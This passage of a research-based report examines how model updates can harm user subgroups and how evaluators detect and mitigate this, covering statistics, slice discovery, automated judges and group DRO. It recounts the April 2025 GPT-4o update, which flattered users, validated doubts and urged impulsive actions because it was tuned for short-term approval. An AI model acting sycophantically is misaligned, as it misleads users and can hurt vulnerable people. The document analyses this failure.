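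The experiment shows what training can do when some users are both recognisable and willing to reward harmful answers. It can't measure how many real users are like that, because the researchers designed the simulated ones. Paid raters' choices are harder to exploit this way because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

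The update included changes to how the model used memory, more recent data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

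Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model felt "slightly off", and several worried about its tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the good results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

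By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the failure, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also notes that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

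The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each release, and let some volunteers try updates early. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even when user trials looked good, and to publish known limitations with each update, including small ones.

This is good evidence that a model can do well in a trial based on average approval and still be unfit for release. It's weaker evidence of harm to a minority, because OpenAI didn't report results by user group. The flattery may have made the answers worse for most people, including many who liked them at first.

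### Users in mental distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users show signs of distress in a given week and compared a new version of GPT-5 with the August version and with GPT-4o.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Unsatisfactory answers in live use, compared with August | Automated test score, August → new version | Unsatisfactory answers in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
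|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% fewer | 27% → 92% | 39% fewer |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% fewer | 77% → 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% fewer | 50% → 97% | 42% fewer |

These small shares represent many people. City AM's *ChatGPT* article converts the 0.07% into about 560,000 people a week, which implies about 800 million weekly users. Of those users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million. The categories overlap, and OpenAI cautions that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change substantially.

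An ordinary user trial would be unlikely to detect harm to groups this small. Among 10,000 randomly chosen users, about seven would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If all seven switched from approving of the model to disapproving, the overall approval rate would fall by 0.07 percentage points, but chance alone could easily move it by half a point.

The automated tests in the table probably exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models did not handle well, so the older version was bound to score poorly. The clinicians' ratings are more informative, although clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests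 for future models.

OpenAI's accounts of the April update don't compare how vulnerable users fared before and after it, and no published study appears to have done so. The company could still run the same sensitive conversations through the old and updated versions and have clinicians rate the answers without knowing which version produced them. That would show whether the model's answers to people in distress got worse, but not what those people then did. To learn that, OpenAI would need to have followed up with the users in its trial, and a small trial would have included very few vulnerable users.

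## How can an evaluator tell that a group has got worse?

An evaluator can check whether an update has harmed a group by running the old and new versions on the same items from that group and testing whether the score fell by more than chance would explain. The main difficulty is getting enough items. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes several hundred items from the group, and a large test set may include only a few dozen. A fall can also come from a faulty test, for example when a translated question no longer matches its answer.

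### Groups, measures and data

An evaluation can test a hypothesis stated in advance, which Barocas and colleagues call confirmatory, or look for possible problems, which they call exploratory. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory. A confirmatory evaluation has to account for everything else that could affect the results, so it is practical only for a few groups. A developer who doesn't know which groups an update might have hurt can start by exploring, then test any apparent drop in performance on new data.

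Evaluators can define groups by social categories, such as race and gender, or by observable properties, such as skin tone and hairstyle. Social categories matter because some of these groups are already disadvantaged. But evaluators using existing data often can't ask people which groups they belong to, and guessing from appearance causes errors and imposes labels that people may reject.

The right measure depends on the harm. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital that uses a risk score to choose patients for extra care after they go home. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the extra care. The false negative rate is the share the score missed among patients who later had to return to hospital. An update could select more people from a group and still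 miss more of those who need help, if it selected the wrong people.

User votes reflect more than accuracy, so a group's approval of a model can fall even when the answers it receives are no less accurate. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, studied 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. When one answer to a mathematics problem was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, perhaps because they preferred one style of explanation.

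An evaluator can reuse an existing dataset, collect material from the web, use records from the product or recruit people to supply data. Existing datasets are cheap, but they often contain few people from small groups and don't record who belongs to which group. Records from the product reflect real use, including its imbalances. For example, about 30% of the prompts in the LMArena data concerned programming and software. In the same data, none of the eight Claude models ranked in the top 20 overall, but three ranked in the top five for data processing and analysis.

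Groups can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that face-recognition systems failed to match photographs of Asian people more often than those of Black or white people, but it notes that the difference may be due to the time between the two photographs in each pair. Barocas and colleagues suggest testing a range of values for such factors. Holding a factor constant is simpler but can hide a problem. For instance, poor lighting affects face detection more for people with darker skin, and a test in good light would not reveal this.

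### How many items it takes

If an evaluator tests the two versions on separate random samples, the number of items needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p is the group's true accuracy before the update and q is its accuracy afterwards. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 75%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 items. If the group makes up 1% of the data, a random sample would have to contain about 109,000 items to include that many. Collecting items from the group deliberately is usually much cheaper.

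Testing both versions on the same items reduces the number of items needed, because an item that is easy or hard for one version is usually easy or hard for the other. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* recommends a paired test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test ignores the items on which the two versions agree. If accuracy has not changed, each remaining item is as likely to have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

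The number of items needed is then

n = 7.85 × (share of items on which the versions disagree − fall²) / fall².

If the two versions disagree on 15% of items, detecting a five-point fall in accuracy takes 7.85 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 460 items. About 69 of those would change, with 46 going from right to wrong and 23 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, at least 46 of the 69 would go from right to wrong only about 0.4% of the time.

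| Share of items on which the versions disagree | Items needed from the group | Random items needed if the group is 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 180 | 18,000 |
| 15% | 460 | 46,000 |
| 25% | 780 | 78,000 |
| 35% | 1,090 | 109,000 |

The last row matches the figure for separate samples because two versions with these accuracies would disagree on 35% of items if their results were unrelated. An evaluator who wants to detect only falls in accuracy can use a one-sided test, which reduces the 460 to about 365.

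Some results change even without an update. When the researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B twice in the same way, the result changed on 1.3% of items. Changing the hardware or the software that ran the model raised this to as much as 2.8%. Gains and losses were about equally common, but these changes still add noise, so it is best to run both versions on the same hardware and software.

These formulas also assume that each item is independent. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed a study of speech recognition with 4,282 recordings but only 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found that the effect of race on errors depended on gender. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, they no longer had enough evidence to conclude this. A hundred more recordings of the same few people would provide little information about the rest of their group.

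*Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using at least 300 test items for languages where items are scarce. Tiwari and colleagues tested two models in 16 African languages and found that scores based on 50 to 100 items were very unstable. But 300 items would reveal a five-point fall in accuracy only about 62% of the time, even if the old and new versions of a model were tested on the same items and exactly one of them was right on 15% of those items. Tiwari and colleagues also conclude that small samples overstate accuracy, which is doubtful because random samples of any size give the right accuracy on average.

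### Testing many groups at once

If an evaluator tests 50 groups at the 5% level and none has changed, two or three on average will show a significant change by chance. About half of those changes will be falls, so the evaluator should expect one or two groups to wrongly appear to have got worse. The chance of at least one such false result is about 72%.

The group with the worst result will also look worse than it is. If each of the 50 unchanged groups has 460 items, and the two versions' results differ on 15% of them, the largest apparent fall will typically be about four points. With 100 items per group, it will be about nine points. Even when the worst group's results really have fallen, the measured fall usually includes some bad luck, so it tends to shrink when someone tests the group again.

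The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups. With 50 groups, each fall must be significant at the 0.1% level, and the number of items needed per group rises from 460 to about 1,000. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares this with two less strict methods. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. Alpha-investing tests groups in sequence, starting with a budget for false alarms and adding to it each time it flags a group, so it works best when the evaluator starts with the groups that seem most likely to have got worse.

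*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* proposes a test for the largest fall among several benchmarks, which would also work for groups that don't overlap. For each group, the test measures how many standard errors the changed items are from an even split between gains and losses. It then simulates coin tosses for all the groups many times and records the largest departure from an even split each time. If the real largest departure is greater than 95% of the simulated ones, at least one group has probably got worse.

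In one case, this test detected a possible problem that the average did not show. After developers stored the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with 8 bits, its accuracy across all benchmarks fell by only 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. But chance would produce a largest fall on a single benchmark as big as the one observed only 1.4% of the time. The study tested 17 altered models or setups, so one such result could still be a false alarm.

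### Looking for groups nobody named

Slice discovery searches a test set for groups of similar items on which a model does badly, so nobody has to think of the groups in advance. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines such a slice by the condition

average loss in the slice > average loss overall + ε,

where ε is the smallest difference worth reporting. The items should also be as alike as possible, so that a person can make sense of them. To study an update, an evaluator can replace the loss with the change in loss from the old version to the new one.

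*Domino* (2022), a well-known method for images, works much like the search that Eyuboglu and colleagues used on photo-tagging services. According to *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (2024), Domino groups items that have similar content and similar errors, then describes each group in words. The search needs data the model did not train on, because modern models often make almost no mistakes on their training items.

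The main risk, as with those services, is finding a slice that appears to have got worse only by chance. For example, an update might change 10% of the results, half for better and half for worse, and an algorithm might then compare 1,000 clusters of 50 items each. Even if no real group lost anything, the worst cluster would typically appear to have fallen by about 14 points. An evaluator can check for this by searching half the data for slices and testing them on the other half.

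A slice can also be misleading if it leaves out some of the items that fit its description. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested slice-discovery algorithms with human users. According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), that study found that models which did badly on a discovered slice often did not do badly on all the items that fit its description. The stop-sign slice from Google's update, for example, probably left out about a third of the stop signs.

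*What Is Wrong with My Model?* therefore treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses, and offers a tool that looks for every item matching a description so that an evaluator can test them all. For example, if a slice seemed to consist of Spanish questions about rent, the evaluator would collect every such question from the unused half of the data and compare the two versions on them. If there were too few, someone would have to write more.

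### Groups too small to measure alone

Sometimes an evaluator can't get more data. Herlihy and colleagues sampled 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. Of the 620 women over 80 in the sample, only six were Hispanic. Dividing patients by race, age and gender produced 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 members. Evaluators often leave out groups this small or combine them into a category such as "other".

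Structured regression estimates a small group's score partly from related groups. It models each group's true score as a baseline plus separate effects for race, age, gender and the exact combination of the three. It can also include other recorded facts, such as the average number of earlier hospital stays. It chooses the effects that minimise

sum over groups of (n / σ²) × (modelled score − observed score)² + λ × (total size of the effects),

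where n is the number of people in the group and σ² is the variance of a single person's result. The first part keeps the modelled scores close to the observed ones, especially for large groups. The second discourages effects that the data do not clearly support. If λ is zero, the method reproduces the observed scores. If λ is very large, every group gets the same score. The researchers chose λ by repeatedly setting aside a tenth of the data and checking how well the model predicted it.

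To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, drew 20 samples of 5,000 and compared the estimates with the true figures. The estimates were substantially more accurate than each group's own average, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The margins of error were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older methods that also pull estimates towards an average worked about as well. But the margins of error for the false negative rate were still too wide to tell whether groups differed, and the researchers warn that this is not evidence that the groups were equal.

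Prediction-powered smoothing, which Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, introduced in September 2026, combines a few reliable labels with many cheap predictions. A prediction might be a language model's rating of an answer, or the share of earlier models that got a question right. The method first estimates each group's score as

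average label + λ × (average prediction for all items − average prediction for labelled items).

For example, an automated judge might approve 80% of a service's conversations in Swahili. In a random sample of 100, people approve 70% and the judge approves 82%. With λ, the weight on the correction, set to 1, the estimate is 70 + (80 − 82) = 68%. The estimate is below 70% because the judge's ratings suggest that the sample was slightly easier than the rest. The method estimates λ from the data, so a judge whose ratings don't match people's has little influence.

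The next step is smoothing. The final estimate is

γ × (the group's own estimate) + (1 − γ) × (the score expected from other groups), with γ = σ² / (σ² + d).

σ² measures how much groups' true scores differ from the model's predictions, and d is the squared standard error of the group's own estimate. If true scores typically differ from predictions by 6 points, and a small group's estimate has a standard error of 12 points, γ is 36 / (36 + 144) = 0.2. If that group's own estimate is 60% and its predicted score is 75%, its final estimate is 72%. For a large group with the same estimate and predicted score but a standard error of 2 points, γ is 0.9 and the final estimate is 61.5%.

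Kawano and colleagues tested this with Microsoft's phi-4 model on 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 task types. They sampled 10% of the questions, about 27 per type, and repeated the sampling 100 times. The table shows the typical error in percentage points with a weak predictor and a strong one. The weak predictor was whether an earlier mathematics model had answered the question correctly, and the strong one was the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly.

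| Method | Weak predictor | Strong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Labels and predictions, λ fixed at 1 | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Labels and predictions, λ estimated | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| With smoothing across task types | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| With more smoothing between related types | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Most of the gain came from the predictions, and smoothing alone added little. In a second test, on people's 1-to-100 ratings of chatbot answers, smoothing narrowed the 95% interval from 15 points to 7 in the quarter of groups that were hardest to measure.

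Smoothing can hide the harm an evaluator is looking for. In the example where γ is 0.2, if the small group's true accuracy fell by 15 points and nothing else changed, its smoothed estimate would fall by only about 3 points. It would fall further only if the predictions also fell. Both papers tested their methods on scores at one point in time, not on changes between versions. A smoothed estimate is a reasonable guide to where to collect more data, but it is weak evidence that an unusual small group is unharmed.

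### Gaps that even the best model would have

Scores can differ between groups even if the model is as good as possible for each. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses causal diagrams of the data to study when this happens. In the simplest case, groups differ in features such as health, but people with the same features face the same risk regardless of group.

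For example, a hospital might want to predict which patients will have to return within a month. Low-risk patients have a 10% chance of returning and high-risk patients a 40% chance, and nothing in the records allows a more precise prediction.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 80% | 40% |
| High-risk patients | 20% | 60% |
| Patients who return | 16% | 28% |
| Accuracy of the best model | 84% | 72% |

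The most accurate prediction for every patient is that they will not return. This is right for 90% of low-risk patients and 60% of high-risk ones, which gives 84% accuracy in group A and 72% in group B. No model with the same information could be more accurate in either group, so the 12-point gap doesn't show that the model treats group B badly.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole population to match each group's mix of features before comparing the two. In this example, reweighting everyone to 40% low-risk and 60% high-risk gives an accuracy of 72%, the same as in group B, so the difference in risk explains the gap.

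An explained gap can still reflect a bad model. A model trained on too few high-risk patients might predict that all of them would return, and be right for only 40%. Its accuracy would be 80% in group A and 60% in group B, and reweighting would remove that gap too. The method shows that the gap comes from high-risk patients, but it doesn't show whether a better model could reduce it.

The right adjustment also depends on what causes the gap. If the same symptoms carry different risks in the two groups, adjusting for symptoms will not generally explain the gap. Pfohl and colleagues found signs of both situations in US census data, where differences in recorded features explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when models predicted income than when they predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

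An evaluator checking whether a group got worse can avoid this problem by running both versions on the same patients. Comparing last month's results for the old version with this month's results for the new one reintroduces the problem, because the mix of patients within the group may have changed.

Selection bias is harder to correct. It arises when a case's chance of entering the data depends on something related to the result, such as whether a user complained. Kawano and colleagues simulated this with the chatbot ratings by making answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to enter the sample. The resulting estimates of satisfaction were too low, and collecting more ratings narrowed the margins of error without correcting the estimates.

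The same bias could make quality appear to fall after an update when it hasn't. If 80% of answers are good, but each bad answer is twice as likely to reach reviewers as each good one, only 67% of the answers they see will be good. A company that released a new version together with a more prominent complaint button could therefore see a false 13-point drop, perhaps only among the users who noticed the button. Pfohl and colleagues show that an evaluator can't generally correct such a bias without making assumptions about how cases entered the data. Kawano and colleagues therefore recommend choosing cases at random, with a known chance of selection for each.

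### Tests that work less well in some languages

A score can also be less valid in one language than in another. Many multilingual tests are translations of English ones, and a mistranslation can change the right answer while the answer key stays the same. A model that understands the language well will lose marks on those items, while a weaker one may get some of them right by guessing. An update that improves a model's Yoruba could therefore lower its score on badly translated items. Tiwari and colleagues, whose test consists of translated sentence pairs, acknowledge that translation errors may have affected their results. Fluent speakers can check for this by reviewing the items that were marked right before the update and wrong after it.

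Automated judges cause a different problem, because a language model that grades answers may itself be weak in the language. The share of answers it approves is

a × s + (1 − a) × f,

where a is the share of answers that are actually good, s is how often the judge approves a good answer and f is how often it approves a bad one. If a changes, the measured score changes by only (s − f) times as much.

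A judge might approve 95% of good answers and 5% of bad ones in English, but 70% and 30% in Yoruba. If 80% of answers are good in both languages, the measured scores will be 77% in English and 62% in Yoruba, a 15-point gap with no real difference in quality. If an update then reduces the share of good answers to 70% in both languages, the measured score falls by nine points in English but only four in Yoruba, although the true fall is ten points in both. Detecting a four-point fall instead of a ten-point one also takes at least six times as many items.

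To reduce this problem, an evaluator can have fluent speakers grade a random sample of answers in each language, separately for the old and new versions, and use their grades to correct the judge's. A judge that is good in English may need much more correction in Yoruba. A judge's accuracy on single answers is a poor guide to how well it compares groups. In Kawano and colleagues' chatbot test, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.40 with people's ratings of individual answers, but 0.93 with the average ratings of groups.

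### Outcomes that the old model has changed

In medicine, evaluators can often compare a model's predictions with what later happened to patients. But doctors may have acted on those predictions and changed the outcomes. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions and correctly links a drug to higher risk. Doctors who see the score take patients off the drug, and fewer of those patients need emergency care. A developer then trains a new score on the patients' original records and the later admissions. The drug seems safer in those data than it is, so the new score underestimates its danger.

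This also makes it hard to compare the two scores. The old score might have predicted a 30% risk of admission for patients on the drug. If their doctors then stopped the drug and only 10% were admitted, a new score that predicts 10% would look much more accurate. But if the new score replaced the old one, doctors would have less reason to stop the drug, and admissions could rise towards 30% again. If doctors acted on the old score more often for one group of patients, that group would have benefited most from it, but the score would also look least accurate for them.

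Liley and colleagues show that repeated updates can make predictions swing up and down. In a simple case, a patient's risk is 40% if nobody acts, and doctors reduce it by half the risk that the current score predicts. The first score predicts 40%, so the actual risk falls to 20%. The next score predicts 20%, so doctors do less and the risk rises to 30%. Later scores settle at about 27%. But if doctors reduce the risk by the full amount predicted, the scores keep alternating between 40% and zero. These results come from a simplified model, not hospital data, and the model assumes that each developer ignores the effect of the previous score.

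One remedy is to choose some patients at random and not calculate a score for them. Their outcomes show what happens without the score, as in a clinical trial, but these patients lose any benefit it would have brought. The two sets of patients are different people, so the evaluator can't compare versions item by item and needs the larger sample of 1,090. The smaller the group, the more patients must go without a score to reach that number. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, detecting a fall in good outcomes from 80% to 75% would mean withholding the score from about 109,000 people chosen at random. Withholding it from 1,090 members of the group would give the same information, but then only members of that group would lose any benefit from the score.

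## Can training protect the worst-served group, and what does it cost the others?

A developer who knows that a model serves a group badly can make that group's errors count more in training. On three standard tests, the best-known method for this raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Much simpler methods do nearly as well. But these methods do little for a group missing from the training data. Methods that aim for equal results can also leave every group worse off.

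### Minimising the largest loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, which is

sum over groups of (group's share of the examples × group's average loss).

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises

the largest of the groups' average losses.

Sagawa and colleagues made this practical for large neural networks in the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds. An earlier algorithm picked out the group with the highest loss at each step, and they found that it could be unstable. Theirs gives every group a weight and shifts the weights gradually. Each training step has three parts:

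1. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × the group's current loss), where η sets how fast the weights move.
2. Divide every weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss, which is the sum of each group's weight times its loss.

Suppose groups A and B both start with a weight of 0.5, A's loss is 0.2, B's is 1.2, and η is 1. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 1.22 = 0.61 for A and 0.5 × 3.32 = 1.66 for B. Dividing by the total of 2.27 gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73, so B's loss now counts almost three times as much as A's. If the next adjustment lowers B's loss to 0.9 and raises A's to 0.3, the weights become 0.17 and 0.83. B's weight keeps growing as long as its loss is higher than A's. A smaller η slows this growth. With η at 0.1, the first update would give weights of 0.475 and 0.525.

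The extra steps add less than 5% to the training time. The main extra work is labeling every training example with its group, which the method requires.

### Why it also needs strong regularisation

With the usual settings, group DRO made no difference on the celebrity portraits. Like reweighting, it has little effect on a network large enough to fit every training image. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. They either put a large penalty on the model's internal weights or stopped the training early.

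| Training | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | Portraits: average | Portraits: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty, adjusted for group size | 93.7% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% |

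The penalty alone made things worse for the worst-served group. When a model can't fit every training example, ordinary training leaves the mistakes in the small groups, where they affect the average least. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ordinary training got 35.7% of the worst group's training images right, while group DRO got 97.5%.

Even with the penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1 point for the largest group. To account for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss (last row of the table), where n is the number of training examples and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,498, so the small group gets more weight. With C = 4, they overcompensated, and the small groups gained at the expense of the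 large ones.

After a wider search for good settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on the worst Waterbirds group and 88.9% on the worst group of portraits.

### Cheaper methods

A developer can also balance the groups by discarding surplus examples, which on Waterbirds leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared this with group DRO on four datasets. Worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% with balanced data, 80.5% with group DRO and 73.5% with ordinary training. A pass through the balanced data took 5 minutes instead of 39. Group DRO's lead came mainly from one dataset, where the task is to judge whether two sentences contradict each other.

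Ordinary training did surprisingly well in this comparison, with 85.5% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 79.7% on the worst group of portraits. This is probably because of how Idrissi and colleagues chose the final model. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which is set aside for such choices. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points with ordinary training and by 14.9 points with group DRO. So a developer may be able to get much of the protection by using worst-group accuracy to choose among finished models.

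Another low-compute method retrains only the last layer of a network. The earlier layers pick out features of an image, such as a beak or a patch of water, and the last layer weighs them to reach an answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested an ordinary Waterbirds model on images with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a model trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds scored 94% on the grey images, though only 38.4% on the originals. These models could recognise the birds well, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

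Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set of fresh images with equal numbers from each group. This takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even with more than a million images. The method may work less well outside the standard tests. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could help the worst-served group but that the models remained susceptible to misleading cues.

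### When the training data have no group labels

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a model's early mistakes instead of group labels on the training data. The method trains a first model briefly, then trains a second model that sees the examples the first got wrong many more times than the rest. A briefly trained model tends to rely on the misleading cue, so its mistakes are concentrated in the groups for which the cue fails. On Waterbirds, the first model got about 260 training images wrong, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds in forest. That group makes up 1.2% of the training data but 19% of the mistakes.

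The table shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, as Kirichenko and colleagues collected them. They give no averages for balanced data.

| Method | Waterbirds | Portraits | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% / 98.1% | 46.9% / 95.3% | 65.9% / 82.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| Discarding surplus examples | 89.1% / – | 85.6% / – | 68.9% / – |
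| Retraining the last layer | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| Upweighting past errors | 86.7% / 93.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% | 72.6% / 78.6% |

Across four datasets, retraining a model with more weight on the examples it first got wrong closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO, a method that uses group labels during training. The retraining method still needs some group labels to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 86.7% to 62.5%. A small validation set with group labels was enough to prevent this, and 119 images worked as well as the full 1,199.

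The method also looks weaker against a well-tuned alternative. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, it averaged 74.1% over the four datasets, barely more than ordinary training. Giving each class equal weight, which also requires no group labels in training, averaged 76.2%.

### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Researchers developed most of these methods on the same few datasets, so Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models to test 20 methods on 12 datasets, including hospital notes and chest X-rays. In the main comparison, neither the training nor the validation data had group labels, so methods that need them used class labels instead.

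Whether the methods helped depended on why the group was badly served. Yang and colleagues also balanced the training of the last layer and of the earlier layers separately, to find out which part of a network mattered.

| Reason for the poor results | Worst-group gain from balancing the last layer | Worst-group gain from balancing the earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| A misleading cue | +8.1 | −0.3 |
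| A rare class | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| A rare group | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| A group missing from the training data | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Gains were large where the model had already learned the right features but weighted them badly. If a group is simply rare, the model may not have learned the features that group needs, and a new last layer can't supply them. No method worked well for groups missing from the training data. On the three datasets with such groups, worst-group accuracy averaged 46.5% with ordinary training and 46.2% with group DRO, and no method in the comparison gained more than 1.5 points. But pre-training image models on larger and more varied collections consistently helped the worst-served group.

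Yang and colleagues also found a way to choose between models without group labels. They kept the version with the highest accuracy on its worst class, such as "blond". Across six datasets, this gave worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points lower than the best possible choice, compared with 15 points lower when choosing by overall accuracy.

Higher worst-group accuracy can come with more false alarms, however. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. An old model flags 50 patients, 25 of whom are ill, and a new one flags 200, 40 of whom are ill. Accuracy on the ill patients, the worst-served group, rises from 50% to 80%. But precision, the share of flagged patients who are ill, falls from 50% to 20%, and overall accuracy falls from 95% to 83%. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off in real data, where models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their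 worst class.

### What the other groups lose

The fall in average accuracy can understate the loss for groups that were already well served. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues report that an ordinary model was 99.3% accurate for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water and about 73% for each of the two rare combinations. The common combinations make up 95% of the training images, and the ordinary model got 98.6% of such images right. With group DRO, average accuracy was 93.5% and no group scored below 91.4%, so accuracy on the common combinations must have been between 93.2% and 93.6%, about five points lower than with the ordinary model.

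Replacing the ordinary model with the protected one would therefore cause an absolute regression of about five points on the common combinations and a gain of at least 18 points on the rare ones. Among 10,000 birds in the same proportions, the protected model would make at least 470 more mistakes on the common combinations and at least 90 fewer on the rare ones. It lowers average accuracy only if the average gives most of its weight to the common combinations. If all four groups counted equally, average accuracy would rise from 85.4% to at least 91.4%.

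Protecting the worst-served group lowers accuracy more for the others when one model can't serve both well. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, built an artificial example with a majority group of 80% and a minority of 20%. A simple linear model can classify either group perfectly, but not both at once. They used a method related to group DRO that gives more weight to examples with high losses and doesn't need group labels. The minority's accuracy rose from 54% to 67%, but the majority's fell from 89.3% to 68.7%. For every 1,000 people, the minority gained 26 correct answers and the majority lost 165. A more flexible model, or one that knew each person's group, could have avoided much of the drop in the majority's accuracy.

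### Levelling down

In those examples, the majority did worse so that the minority could do better. Levelling down makes one group worse off without helping anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* illustrates it with a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the system catches 80% of future cancers in white patients and 60% in Black patients. The developer can raise the rate for Black patients to 70% by flagging more of them, but going further would cause too many false alarms. To make the groups equal, the developer could then flag fewer white patients until the system caught only 70% of their cancers too. For every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, the system would miss 100 more, and no Black patient would benefit.

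Standard methods do this because they look for the most accurate model that satisfies a rule of equality. Reversing a model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy only slightly, so the way to close a gap that loses the least accuracy is usually to reverse some in both groups. The paper shows that in two widely used software packages, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, applying the rule raised the worse-off group's results and lowered the better-off group's.

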